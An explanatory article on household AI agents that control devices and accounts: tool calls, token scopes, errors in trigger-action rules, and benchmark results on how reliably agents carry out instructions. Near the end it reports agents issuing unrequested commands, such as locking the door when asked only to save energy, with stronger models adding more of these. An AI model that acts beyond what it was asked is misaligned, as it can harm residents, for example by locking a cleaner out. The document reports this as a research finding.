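# Safe delegation to AI agents that control household devices and personal accounts

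## What household agents control and how they act

A household agent is a computer program that can operate the devices in a home or the personal accounts of someone who lives there. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it can only describe how to turn down a thermostat. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, which are pieces of software that each carry out one operation, such as setting a temperature, sending an email or placing an order. A person who delegates to an agent no longer carries out the operation and often no longer chooses it. How safe this is depends on whether people in the home can limit what the agent does, see what it did and reverse it.

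### From apps to rules to agents

In the first connected homes, each device usually came with its own app. Someone with a smart bulb, lock and thermostat from three manufacturers had three apps and three logins, and controlled each device manually from a phone.

Trigger-action rules took over some of that work. Users write these "if this happens, do that" instructions for devices or online services, such as "if the last phone leaves the house, lock the door". The website IFTTT, short for "if this, then that", let people link services and devices in this way, and by September 2015 its users had publicly shared almost 225,000 rules. Samsung's SmartThings and Home Assistant, an open-source program that runs on a computer in the home, brought the same kind of rule to devices from many makers. People make typical mistakes when writing these rules, but a rule does the same thing each time its trigger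 fires, and anyone who can open it can read what it will do.

With language models, the software began to choose the operation as well as carry it out. Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* (2024) introduced an architecture through which a model could control devices. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports that Gemini for Home entered early access in October 2025 and has since replaced Google Assistant on Google's smart-home speakers, displays, cameras and doorbells. In an example from Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026), a customer tells Alexa+, Amazon's language-model assistant, that a child's soccer jersey needs a deep clean but has a cold-wash label. Alexa+ then picks one of the washing machine's 30 cycle options, with an extra rinse and a low spin. Unlike with a rule, the customer doesn't have to name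 a cycle or know which ones exist.

Households still use automation rules, and agents now write many of them. In the Google Home app, a subscriber can type a description of an automation and get back a draft to adjust and save. Amazon reports that customers who move to Alexa+ set up twice as many Routines, its name for automations. A household in late 2026 may therefore have one thermostat controlled by rules that people wrote, rules that a model wrote, and a model acting on the spot.

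### An example home

Two adults live in a house with their fifteen-year-old and a lodger in the back bedroom. A cleaner comes once a week. The house has a smart lock on the front door, a thermostat in the hall and a camera in the living room. One of the adults set up these devices and connected them to a household agent, which can also use that adult's email account and pay with a card that both adults share.

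The account holder is the person whose login controls the agent and its settings, in this case the adult who set it up. Incidental users are people affected by a home's devices who did not set them up. Here they are the teenager, the lodger, the cleaner and the second adult, even though the second adult pays half the card bill. Makers have begun to notice incidental users. In November 2026, Home Assistant invited complaints from everyone in its users' homes, "including the people who didn't set it up", according to Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026).

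### One request, step by step

Suppose the account holder tells a speaker in the hall that it feels chilly and asks for last night's heating setting. Commercial makers publish little about how their products handle such a request, but Home Assistant documents its own process, including sample code, and tool-using agents share the general pattern.

1. The software turns the speech into text and sends it to the model, together with written instructions and a list of available tools. Each tool has a name, usually a description in ordinary words, and a specification of the inputs that it accepts.
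2. The model replies with a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the inputs for it. Here the first calls would be lookups: the hall is at 17 degrees, and last night's setting was 20.
3. Home Assistant checks the inputs against the specification and runs the tool. It then returns the result, or an error message if the tool failed.
4. The model receives that result and produces another call, this time to set the thermostat to 20. In the sample code this can go on for at most ten rounds.
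5. When no tool result is waiting for a response, the model's last message goes back to the person: the heating is now at 20.

The model writes that last message after reading the tool results. The message is usually right, but the result the thermostat returned is better evidence of what happened than the sentence the speaker plays.

*SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,100 test tasks from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, puts the same loop into mathematical form. Five things describe the home at turn $t$: its rooms $R$, its devices $D$, a map $\phi$ that places every device in a room, the current state $X_t$ of the devices, and the services $S$ that they offer. Written together, they are

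$$H_t = (R, D, \phi, X_t, S).$$

An action $a = [d_j.s_k(\mathbf{p})]$ calls service $s_k$ on device $d_j$ with inputs $\mathbf{p}$, for instance "thermostat, set temperature, 20". The action moves the home from state $H_t$ to a new state, $H_{t+1} = T(H_t, a)$. A control task counts as a success only if the final state meets the goal and every irrelevant device is unchanged, so an agent asked to warm the hall fails if it also switches off the camera.

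The simulator behind *SMH-Bench* rejects invalid operations, as Home Assistant does with malformed inputs. It would reject a request for 200 degrees, but it accepts a request for 26 when the person wanted 20, because 26 is a valid setting. Each task consists of a starting state, an instruction, a dialogue history, a user memory and a goal, written $\tau = (H_0, u, C, M, g)$. This formula includes what one user said and likes, but leaves out the preferences of anyone else in the home, such as a lodger who would prefer 18.

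The model may also see only part of a conversation. Home Assistant can use models that run on the household's own hardware through a program called Ollama. With these models, it keeps only the latest 20 messages per conversation by default, according to Home Assistant's *Ollama* page. If the account holder says in passing "don't unlock the door for anyone tonight", that restriction can be dropped as the conversation continues, but it would stay if it were in the agent's written instructions.

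### Tokens and scopes

A thermostat may accept commands from any program on the home network that has been paired with it. An agent needs a credential to use an email account, usually an access token. This is a stored credential that lets a program use the account without the password, but only for a permitted set of operations, called the scope, such as reading mail but not sending it. Typically the account holder signs in once with the mail provider and approves the request, and the provider issues a token. The agent's email tool then presents the token with every call, and the provider refuses any operation outside the scope.

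The token identifies the account but not who is speaking. If the fifteen-year-old asks the hall speaker to read out the latest message from school, the mail provider receives the same token as when the account holder asks. Only the agent or the platform it runs on can distinguish between the two.

Home Assistant provides examples of both narrow and wide permissions. Its basic tool set, Assist, reaches only the devices the owner has chosen to expose and cannot perform administrative tasks. Outside programs can connect to Home Assistant through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models. To address any tool set other than Assist by name, they need an administrator's access token.

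Tools also carry labels that mark them as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or reaching outside the home. If a tool's developer declares none, it gets the most cautious ones. These labels only guide the model's decisions about when to call a tool, whereas a token's scope limits what the model can do. If the token does not cover sending mail, the model cannot send any, even if it wrongly decides to try.

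### What the main products could do in late 2026

**Alexa+** has the widest commercial reach of the home assistants described here. At launch, Amazon said it could control lights and vacuum cleaners, book restaurants, order groceries and food delivery, and work through websites unsupervised, for example to get an oven repaired. In July 2026 the company added a toolkit that lets device makers connect their full range of features, with the lock maker Yale Home among the first brands. It also announced checkout through Amazon Wallet, which charges the payment method saved in the customer's account. According to PPC Land's *Amazon makes its AI assistant free for Prime members in subscription gambit*, a customer can set a target price for a product, and Alexa+ buys it without further confirmation when the price falls that far, using the default card and address. In the example home, that could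 be the shared card, subject to any restrictions the bank places on agents.

The hardware is cheap. In October, Amazon (2026) began selling a $99.99 Echo Dot with a built-in hub for lights, locks and thermostats. It put the number of people using "the new Alexa experiences" at hundreds of millions, but that count could include people who have never connected a lock. Amazon also reports that customers who upgrade use their smart homes nearly 50% more in the first month. This is weak evidence about lasting use, because Amazon gives no comparison group and people probably experiment more in the first month with any new assistant.

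**Gemini for Home** controls devices by voice, answers questions about the home's status and history, and drafts automations. Its voice assistant was still in early access, in 20 countries, according to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*. Engadget describes routines that Gemini can now trigger based on what a camera sees. The November 2026 updates added home keys in Google Wallet and expanded automation controls (Keverenge, 2026, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*). Many of the other changes fixed existing problems. Later that month, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (Keverenge, 2026) described fixes for bugs in follow-up commands and in stopping music.

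Opting in once makes Google's Gemini available on all eligible devices in the home, including devices added later. Everyone in the home can use it, though some features need separate activation. If a lodger moves in after the account holder opts in, that earlier decision would still cover a new speaker placed outside the lodger's door.

**Home Assistant** takes the opposite approach. The owner must expose a device before voice commands can reach it. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* cites the risk of someone accidentally operating a lock or garage door. For the front door, Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 8* (2024) suggests exposing the sensor that detects whether it is closed, but not the lock. The agent can then report whether the door is shut but cannot operate the lock.

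The program also offers administrators a much wider set of tools that reaches everything in the system. These tools expanded in December 2026, when *2026.12* (Nijhof, 2026) announced an AI assistant that helps set up the home. Releasebot's summary of the release mentions adding integrations and organising rooms and devices, with administrator control and read-only options. An agent with these powers can change the arrangement that other agents and rules depend on, which gives it more control than permission to dim a lamp would. Owners can also turn a script, a saved sequence of steps, into a tool for the model. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* warns that a script needs a good description for the model to find it and use it at the right time.

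General-purpose agents act in the household through personal accounts. ChatGPT's agent, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025, operates a web browser on a remote computer, fills in forms and can read connected email and calendars. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the developer Peter Steinberger first released in late 2025 under another name, runs on a person's own machine. It takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and can use the files, programs and accounts that the person opens to it. Such agents can also work through a browser in which the person has already logged in, and token scopes then don't limit what they can do. A logged-in session generally allows whatever the person could do on that website, so an agent sent to check a delivery date may also be able to change the address.

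### Three ways for delegation to go wrong

Misconfiguration is the oldest problem that agents share with rule-based automation. A misconfiguration is a rule, setting or instruction that runs as written but does not do what the person wanted. Suppose the account holder asks the agent to turn the heating down whenever the living-room camera detects nobody. The agent writes the automation correctly and the camera works, but the fifteen-year-old doing homework upstairs is left in a cold bedroom. The account holder meant "when nobody is home" but gave an instruction that covered only the living room. No error message appears, because no component has failed.

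Permission creep is the gradual growth of an agent's access as people add permissions and do not remove them. For example, an account holder lets an agent read email in March to find a delivery time, send email in May to answer a plumber, and use the card in June. Each permission is sensible for its purpose, but nobody withdrews any of them. By winter, an agent that mostly adjusts the heating can email the account holder's employer and spend both adults' money. Holding more permissions than a task needs is called over-privilege, and researchers had already found it in smart-home apps before language models began controlling household devices.

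People in a home can want conflicting things even when every instruction is clear and every permission is tight. A lodger might ask for 18 degrees, and another adult might ask for 21 five minutes later. The account holder might like to check the living room camera from work without ever having asked the cleaner, who spends two hours a week in front of it. An agent that follows the latest request will keep changing the thermostat, while one that obeys only the account holder will favour whoever happened to install the app.

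## Errors people make when they write home automation rules

On many platforms, a trigger-action rule can also include a condition that must hold when the trigger fires. In "If it begins to rain while the window is open, close the window", the condition is that the window is open. *Practical Trigger-Action Programming in the Smart Home* (Ur et al., 2014) found that rules of this form could express most of the behaviours that people in an online survey wanted from their homes. The study also examined 67,169 programs that IFTTT users had shared and found many unique combinations of triggers and actions, so users were doing more than copying a few popular recipes. In a usability test with 226 people, even those without programming experience quickly learned to write rules with several triggers or actions.

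Later research has not overturned that result, but has found many errors in longer rules and in homes where several rules run at once. People want longer rules. In *Understanding User Needs in Smart Homes and How to Fulfil Them*, Mattioli and Paternò gave 34 students a week to write down automations that would be useful where they lived. The students produced 204, with an average of 3.6 triggers, conditions and actions each. Time and the presence of a person made up more than 40% of the triggers and conditions, and the most common action was sending a notification. All the students came from one digital humanities course and had seen example rules beforehand, so other households may want a different mix.

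### Events and states

An event, such as a door opening, happens at an instant, while a state, such as a door being open, lasts for a while. The two sound almost alike, but a platform has to treat them differently. It runs an event-triggered action once, when the event happens, but a state doesn't determine when or how often the action should run. With the rule "if the door is open, send me a message", the platform could send one message when the door opens, one every minute until it closes, or one as soon as someone saves the rule with the door already open. Some users will expect a different behaviour from the one the designers chose.

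*Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) argues that earlier work neglected this distinction, and reports two user studies on it. Participants interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules for a desired behaviour.

Combining triggers makes the confusion worse. Suppose someone who wants a record of punctual days writes "if I arrive at work and it turns nine o'clock, email me". Both triggers are events, and two events almost never happen at the same moment, so the email goes out only if the person walks in exactly at nine. A rule made of two states, such as "if the door is open and the light is on", can stay true all evening without indicating when to act. Combining one event with any number of states works well, because the event determines when the rule is checked and the states determine whether it runs. The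 person in the first example could get the intended record with "if I arrive at work while it is before nine, email me".

Huang and Cakmak also sorted actions by how long they last. Sending an email is instantaneous. An extended action, such as brewing coffee, takes time and then finishes by itself. A sustained action, such as switching on a light, leaves the device in its new state until something changes it back. Someone who asks for the hall light "when there's movement" may expect it to go off again, but the rule doesn't include an instruction to turn it off.

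Wording affects which of these meanings people have in mind. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023), a controlled study of 11 people with no programming experience, found that the choice of conjunction, the form of the verb and the order of the parts all influenced how participants thought a machine would interpret a rule. Some combinations led them to the right interpretation, and others made mistakes more likely. The sample is tiny and the results are preliminary. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025) also starts from confusion about events, and looks for linguistic clues that guide non-programmers better. Wording matters even more for a household agent than for a rule editor, because an editor with separate menus for events and states makes the person choose between them, while an agent that receives a spoken sentence must choose or ask.

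### Common errors and the interfaces that allow them

*Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces to End User Error*, by Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner, draws nine classes of error from earlier research. Two researchers independently checked whether each error was possible in the January 2019 versions of eight commercial rule interfaces: Amazon Alexa, Google Home, IFTTT, Microsoft Flow, SmartRules, Stringify, Zapier and automate.io.

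| Error | Household example | Interfaces that allowed it, of 8 | Can software detect it from the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | A rule turns the hall light on at 6 p.m. and no rule turns it off | 8 | Yes |
| Conflicting rules | One rule locks the doors at night, another unlocks them when someone comes home | 8 | Yes |
| Chained rules | A rule turns on a heater, and the warmth sets off a rule that opens the window | 6 | Yes |
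| Two events together | "If the lodger arrives and it turns 7 p.m., turn on the oven" | 0 | Yes |
| Two states together | "If the door is open and the light is on, send a message" | 0 | Yes |
| Missing trigger or condition | The porch light goes off at 11 p.m. while the teenager is still out | 3 | No |
| Missing action | A rule locks the front and back doors at 9 p.m. but not the basement door | 6 | No |
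| Secrecy violation | A rule posts the text of each private message on a public page | 8 | Yes |
| Integrity violation | A stranger's new photo on Instagram switches on a light | 7 | Yes |

A rule violates secrecy when it sends information from a more private source to a less private destination. It violates integrity when it lets a less trusted source control a trusted action. Both violations matter far more once an agent reads mail and spends money.

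The two zeros in the table are mostly due to missing features, not good design. Six of the eight interfaces lacked a feature that these errors require, and only two products prevented them on purpose. Stringify showed an error message when the user tried to save such a rule, and SmartRules offered only "if any of these events" and "while all of these states". Adding features to an interface also adds ways to make errors. Users couldn't make the missing-action error in IFTTT in 2019 because it allowed only one action per rule, but Mattioli and Paternò describe how it later added multiple actions for paying customers.

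The last column matters most for anyone hoping that software will catch the mistakes. A program can reject two simultaneous events on logic alone. It can also find a secrecy violation, but it cannot determine whether the person meant to share that photo. It cannot detect a missing condition, because an incomplete rule looks like a complete rule with a simpler purpose. The heating rule that left the teenager's bedroom cold is an example, since it would work well in a home where nobody uses the other rooms. Palekar and colleagues suggest comparing a new rule with similar ones from many other users. If most people who switch off a porch light at 11 p.m. also require that everyone is home, the interface could suggest adding that condition.

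Missing triggers are a partial exception, because software can find some of them automatically. In *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes*, Nandi and Ernst (2016) present a tool that analyses a rule's actions to work out which triggers the rule needs. They tested it on 96 rules that users had written for openHAB, an open-source platform. Suppose a rule turns on the heating if someone is home and the hall is below 17 degrees, but checks this only when a person arrives. If the hall cools down an hour later, the heating stays off. Because the rule already includes the hall temperature, software can infer that a change in temperature should also trigger it. It can't infer that the rule should cover a bedroom the user never mentioned.

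### Predicting what a rule will do

People can inspect a trigger-action rule and still may not predict correctly what it will do. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) reports an online experiment on this with 153 people. It sorts bugs into ten classes, which concern control flow (the order in which rules run and trigger each other), timing, and mistaken expectations about the platform. Palekar and colleagues describe these classes as similar to their own. Each participant saw rules in one of several "temporal paradigms", or schemes for how events and states may appear in a rule. Half of the prewritten rules contained a bug. For most of the ten classes, a bug made it harder for participants to predict correctly what would happen.

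People can therefore read every word of a rule and still be wrong about its effect. *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Bob, who has one rule that locks his door at 7 p.m. and another that unlocks it when he arrives home. He comes home at 8 p.m. and expects the first rule to lock the door behind him, but it won't, because 7 p.m. has already passed. Bob is thinking of a state, "the door is locked in the evening", but he has written a rule that is triggered by an event. Each rule is easy to understand, so someone who checks them one at a time would probably approve both.

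Participants in the experiment judged rules that someone else had written, so they had no goal of their own to compare the rules with. People who write their own rules at home have the advantage of knowing what each rule is for. But many households now approve automations that a model drafted, which is closer to the situation in the experiment.

### Bugs in real Home Assistant setups

People who automate their own homes also get stuck, often on more mundane matters. *Programming of Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems*, by Anik, Gao and colleagues, examines requests for help posted on the Home Assistant forum between March and August 2022. The analysis covers the 190 of 438 discussions that included the person's automation file and an accepted answer with a concrete solution. In 52 of these, the person asked how to build an automation, and in nine, how to improve one. In the other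 129, the person had written an automation that did not work. The fault was in the action in 49 cases, the trigger in 31, the condition in 21, and the automation as a whole in 28.

Some errors are mistakes in YAML, the text format that Home Assistant uses for automations, such as wrong quotation marks or indentation. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024), an earlier version of the study, describes someone who referred to a freezer's temperature sensor incorrectly. The automation didn't run, and Home Assistant displayed an error. This kind of failure is fairly harmless because the owner finds out about it. Missing conditions are worse because the automation runs without making a necessary check, and no error appears.

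Even these fairly technical users confused events with states. Home Assistant has one command that pauses an automation until a trigger fires and another that pauses it until a statement is true, and people used one where they needed the other. If the washing machine has already finished, an automation that waits for it to finish will wait for the next load, whereas one that waits for "the machine is off" can continue at once.

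Anik and colleagues then ran six publicly available YAML checkers on the 129 faulty files. The best checker detected 14 bugs, and none of them fixed any. YAML checkers mostly look at format, so they can miss errors in a well-formed file that describes the wrong behaviour. Silent errors are probably also more common than the forum posts suggest, because people who haven't noticed a problem, such as an unlocked basement door, won't post about it.

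### Finding and repairing a faulty rule

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, observed 30 people for a total of 84 hours as they tried to repair rules in a simulated 3D house with 162 devices. In a real home, where a rule might fire only a couple of times a day, researchers could wait weeks for one problem to appear. Each of the study's five tasks started with rules that were almost right. For instance, rules meant to keep a room bright might sometimes open the shade while people were asleep.

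The researchers divided the work into four stages: noticing the wrong behaviour, finding its cause in the rules, changing the rules, and refining the change until it matched what the user intended. They recorded 16 obstacles across these stages, and participants without tools to help them often failed to fix the rules.

Much of the difficulty comes before people edit a rule. They have to identify one device among many, remember when it acted, and say what it did wrong. In the pilot tests, people who had seen a shade open at the wrong time were unsure whether to select "open the shade" or "close the shade" as the action to change. They found it easier to choose a whole sentence saying that they did not want the shade to open automatically in certain contexts.

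The researchers compared manual editing with two forms of assistance. In one, participants marked moments on a timeline of the devices' history when an action should or should not have happened. In the other, software inferred those moments from what people did by hand. For example, if someone closed a shade shortly after a rule had opened it, the software treated the opening as a likely mistake. In both, an algorithm then proposed changes to the rules and showed what each would have done during the recorded history. Participants with either form of assistance were significantly more successful than those who edited the rules by themselves.

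This is good evidence for letting people point to an unwanted action and choose a repair, although the groups were small, with 30 people divided among three conditions. The inferred version is also risky in a shared home, because the person who closes the shade may not be the person who wanted it open. The software would then be changing a rule when the actual problem is a disagreement between the people who live there.

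Better displays alone may not be enough to help people debug their rules. Shaw (2024), in *Visual Trace Debugging of Smart Home Rules*, built a dashboard that shows events in order, with arrows from causes to effects. Sixteen people used it with and without a filter that hides irrelevant events. They rated the filtered version more highly, but how well they debugged varied significantly with the type of bug and not with the filter. Both versions had the arrows, so the study can't show whether the arrows helped. Other tools try to catch problems before a rule runs. Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello (2019), in *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, took this approach, with examples such as rules that make a lamp flash endlessly or leave a door unexpectedly unlocked.

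### From a stated property to a set of rules

To write good rules, people have to think of every way something could go wrong. AutoTap, a research system from the University of Chicago, lets them state what should always or never be true, then works out the rules for them. For their paper *AutoTap*, Zhang, He and colleagues collected ten such statements from each of 71 smart-device owners to find out what people would ask for. Nearly all fitted seven templates, including "[state] should always be active" and "[event] should never happen when [state]".

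Half of the participants saw example statements first, which led them to write more statements with conditions. Of their statements, 15% were unconditional ones about a single state, such as "Smart refrigerator should always be on," compared with 41% among participants who saw no examples. People may have useful conditions in mind that they don't mention unless prompted.

AutoTap translates each statement into linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. It models the home as a system that changes state when events occur, so any possible history is an infinite sequence of states $s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$. The formula $G\varphi$ means that the statement $\varphi$ holds at every step, $F\varphi$ means that it holds at some step, and $X\varphi$ means that it holds at the next step. A home satisfies a formula only if every possible history does.

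Take the wish "the front door is never unlocked while nobody is home". Let $a$ stand for "nobody is home" and $u$ for "the front door is unlocked". The template "[state] should never be active while [state]" gives

$$\neg F(a \wedge u), \quad\text{which is equivalent to}\quad G(a \rightarrow \neg u).$$

The left side of the formula means that the house is never empty while the door is unlocked, and the right side means that the door is locked whenever the house is empty.

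With two facts that can each be true or false, this small model has four states, and only "empty and unlocked" is forbidden. The home can get there in two ways. The last person can leave without locking the door, or the door can unlock after everyone has gone, perhaps because another rule opens it for a delivery. AutoTap finds such routes in three steps:

1. It builds a graph, called a Büchi automaton, of all the histories that would violate the property, taking into account the devices and any existing rules.
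2. It identifies connections in the graph whose removal would eliminate every violation while keeping every acceptable history.
3. It looks for rules that have the effect of removing those connections.

The *AutoTap* paper works through a similar wish, that the window should be closed whenever it rains. Following the same pattern, the front door needs two rules:

- IF the last person leaves WHILE the front door is unlocked, THEN lock the front door.
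- IF the front door unlocks WHILE nobody is home, THEN lock the front door.

Someone writing rules by hand would probably write only "if the last phone leaves the house, lock the door", which doesn't solve the delivery problem. A rule that always kept the door locked would satisfy the property, but AutoTap's second step excludes it because it would also prevent acceptable behaviour. AutoTap also can't solve the problem by stopping people from leaving, because no device can do that.

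"Never" slightly overstates the result, because the rules react after the door unlocks and the forbidden state can still occur until the lock responds. AutoTap's stated aim is to make undesirable situations either impossible or temporary.

The English sentence also has a second meaning. "Is unlocked" can describe a state, as above, or an event: somebody unlocks the door. The event version uses a different template and a different formula,

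$$\neg F(a \wedge X\,@\text{unlock}),$$

which says that no unlocking may happen while the house is empty. If everyone goes out at eight in the morning and leaves the door unlocked, the house can stand open all day without breaking this version. A system that picked the wrong template could prove that its rules satisfy the formula and still leave the house open to a burglar.

A rule can also fail because the system wrongly registers the home as empty. Suppose it detects who is home by tracking the phones of the four residents. When the cleaner is working alone, the system registers nobody at home. The cleaner unlocks the door to take out the rubbish, and the door locks again behind them. The rule's logic is sound, but one of its inputs is wrong, and checking the rules against the property they are meant to satisfy would not reveal that.

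Zhang, He and colleagues randomly assigned 78 people to use either AutoTap or an ordinary rule interface, and asked each to express seven behaviours from a set of 14. For each of the 14, a larger share of the people using AutoTap got it right. AutoTap also produced working rules for 157 of the 158 sets of correct properties collected in the study. *TAPFixer* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer system that also repairs rules automatically, with a success rate of 86.65%. In the AutoTap comparison, however, participants were given a description of each behaviour, whereas at home they would first have to work out what they wanted.

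### Warnings that people don't want

Tools like these rest on the assumptions that users can state properties and will welcome warnings about suspicious rules. McCall and colleagues tested both in a survey of 447 smart-home users. Participants chose templates for given goals and filled in the blanks. The share who wrote a suitable property ranged from zero in some scenarios to more than 90% in others. Confusing template wording contributed to the failures, as did differences between how people think rules work and how the tools model them.

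The survey also covered 12 patterns that earlier research had treated as signs of trouble, plus a harmless one for comparison. The patterns included loops, rules that set off other rules, rules with opposite effects, and rules that switch something on when no other rule switches it off. Each participant received a definition and an example of each of four patterns, tried to recognise them in sets of rules, and said whether they would want them at home. Participants considered some of the patterns desirable.

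Home automation rules can trigger one another in a chain, which may be intentional. For example, unlocking the front door might turn on the hall light, which then turns on some music. A chain in which unlocking the door turns off the security camera has the same structure, but whether it is a problem depends on who unlocked the door and what the household uses the camera for. A program that blocked every chain would also stop the music.

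Participants still generally agreed that a tool for finding the patterns would help. They repaired faulty rules best when the tool named the rule responsible and gave some context about the state of the home at the time of the problem. However, the survey asked about patterns in general, and people might react differently to a warning about their own front door.

### What a system needs to do with an instruction

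A household agent replaces the rule editor, but someone still has to make the decisions that the editor required. If the account holder says "keep the heating low when we're out", the agent has to know whether to act once when people leave or keep the heating low the whole time they're away, who "we" includes, and when the heating should come back on. It is more practical for the agent to ask only when the possible meanings would lead to different behaviour in that home, since questions about every detail would soon become tiresome. Otherwise, it can act and say which meaning it chose. For any sustained action, the agent should also say when or how the action will end.

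Properties such as "no unlocked door in an empty house" should hold across separate requests. The platform should check human-written rules, model-written automations and direct tool calls against these properties, since any of them can unlock the door. With direct calls, software can refuse an unlock command before it reaches the lock, which is better than AutoTap's approach of locking the door again afterwards. This check should run outside the model so that, like a token's scope, it still applies when the model makes a mistake.

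The survey by McCall and colleagues supports asking the household about problems that depend on intention, rather than blocking them automatically. A useful question describes the situation, for example "When the cleaner unlocks the door, the camera will turn off. Do you want that?" The system should remember the answer so that it doesn't raise the same pattern every week.

The system needs to record each action, when it happened, and the rule or request that caused it, so that repair is possible. People should be able to point to an action they didn't want, see a proposed change, and check what that change would have done over the previous week. This is close to what helped participants in the debugging study, and it doesn't require people to read a rule.

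Missing conditions remain the hardest errors to detect, because nothing in the rule shows what its author forgot. A language model could catch some that older checkers could not, since it can draw on general knowledge about how people live. Before saving the heating rule, for example, it could point out that someone upstairs may still need heat when the living room is empty. How reliably models do this has to be measured.

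## How reliably language-model agents carry out household instructions

When someone speaks to a household agent, the agent chooses between an event and a state and handles the indentation in a YAML file. This removes some errors, but others now occur when the agent interprets the request, and the person may never learn which interpretation it chose.

How often an agent carries out a household instruction correctly depends on the kind of request. Turning on a named lamp is simple control. "Make the bedroom ready for sleep" is vague because it specifies a result but not the devices or settings. Some requests are impossible, such as turning on a humidifier that the house doesn't have. Scheduled sequences, such as starting the dishwasher so that it finishes along with the washing machine, have to work later, when there may be nobody watching. Researchers have tested all four kinds of request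 mostly in simulated homes, where software can check the final state of every device and replay the same evening hundreds of times.

### A simulator with temperature and time

Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, built a simulated home with 17 types of device. The devices follow Matter, an industry standard for how smart-home products communicate, so an agent has to switch on an air conditioner before it can change the fan speed. Each room has a temperature, a humidity, a light level and an air quality, and the simulator updates them every tenth of a second. For temperature, it first adds the effects $\Delta T_i$ of all the running devices to the current value, then moves the result slightly towards a baseline $b$, the temperature at which the room would settle with everything off:

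$$\tilde T = T[n] + \sum_i \Delta T_i[n], \qquad T[n+1] = \tilde T + \alpha\,\Delta t\,(b - \tilde T).$$

With the default values, $\alpha = 0.0002$ and $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds, an unheated room loses half of its difference from the baseline in about 58 minutes. A hall at 20 degrees with a baseline of 17 would be at roughly 18.5 degrees an hour after the heating went off. The room also takes time to warm up, so an agent that has just set the thermostat to 20 can't truthfully report that the hall is at 20. The simulator can also skip ahead in time to show whether a schedule worked.

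The physics is rough, and the paper describes it as a simplified model for testing agents. Humidity follows the same equation with $\alpha = 0.01$, so the difference halves in just over a minute, much faster than in most real rooms.

The benchmark has 600 episodes, 50 for each of 12 categories. The categories cover six types of request (questions about the home, vague complaints, explicit control and three kinds of scheduling), each in a possible and an impossible version. In the possible versions, the agent had to look up the relevant room and then reach the goal, so a lucky guess didn't count. The researchers tested 18 agents, built on models from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.1.

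*SMH-Bench* covers 13 models, some of them newer. The table gives the percentage of tasks that four models completed. The *SMH-Bench* figures come from the setting in which the agent must look up the state of the home itself.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Seo and colleagues | Seo and colleagues | *SMH-Bench* | *SMH-Bench* |
| Simple control | 84 | 86 | 93.3 | 94.0 |
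| Vague requests | 44 | 80 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Control of a device that doesn't exist | 88 | 92 | no such category | no such category |
| Scheduling | 34–50 | 56–72 | 68.7 | 64.0 |

The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the newer models' higher scores may partly reflect easier tasks. Some failures also result from the scoring method. GPT-4.1 often made lights fade in over two or three seconds, but the simulator checked them immediately, before the fade had finished. When the simulator waits three seconds before checking, GPT-4.1's score on vague requests rises from 44% to 62%.

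All of these models are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026, which would probably do better. However, a company that wants its smart speaker to answer quickly may well choose a smaller model. In the simulator, explicit commands took GPT-5.1 an average of 79 seconds and GPT-4.1 an average of 23. Each kind of scheduling took GPT-5.1 more than 110 seconds on average and GPT-4.1 under 30.

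### Simple commands

Agents do well at simple control partly because they get immediate feedback. In more than 40% of the successful control episodes that Seo and colleagues analysed, the agent made an invalid call, read the error message and then corrected itself.

Agents were less reliable in larger homes. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received a summary of the whole home in advance, its success rate across all *SMH-Bench* tasks fell from 95.3% in small flats, with five or six devices on average, to 83.8% in a house with 135 devices. The success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can run on a household's own hardware, fell from 73.3% to 46.7%.

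People also say less than most benchmarks assume. They point at a lamp and say "turn that off", or complain about "that humming noise". *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models that accept sound and images on 1,632 household episodes. The models did well when the speaker named the device, and substantially worse when they had to work it out from a gesture, a sound, a direction or the speaker's identity. For example, the room meant by "Turn off the air conditioning in my room" depends on who is speaking, so an agent that can't tell the residents' voices apart may turn it off in the wrong bedroom.

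### Vague requests

IoTGPT, a research agent, breaks a request like "make the bedroom ready for sleep" into parts, such as adjusting the air conditioner, setting the humidifier and dimming the bedside light. It then finds the commands for each part and fills in the values based on what it has learned about the person's preferences. The person can review the whole proposal once before it runs.

In *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested the agent on 97 tasks with GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. They switched off the review step for this comparison. On first attempts, the agent issued all the required commands in up to 83.5% of tasks, depending on the model. In 8% to 22% of tasks, it issued commands that weren't in the reference answer. For example, when asked to save energy when nobody is home, it turned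 off the appliances but also locked the door.

The researchers point out that some users would welcome the lock. But suppose the home uses phones to detect who is in, and the cleaner, whose phone isn't registered, has stepped into the garden. The agent, asked only to save electricity, would lock the cleaner out. More capable models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, tended to add more actions that nobody requested, so this problem may not disappear as models improve. A simple remedy is to let the agent suggest such actions but not carry them out.

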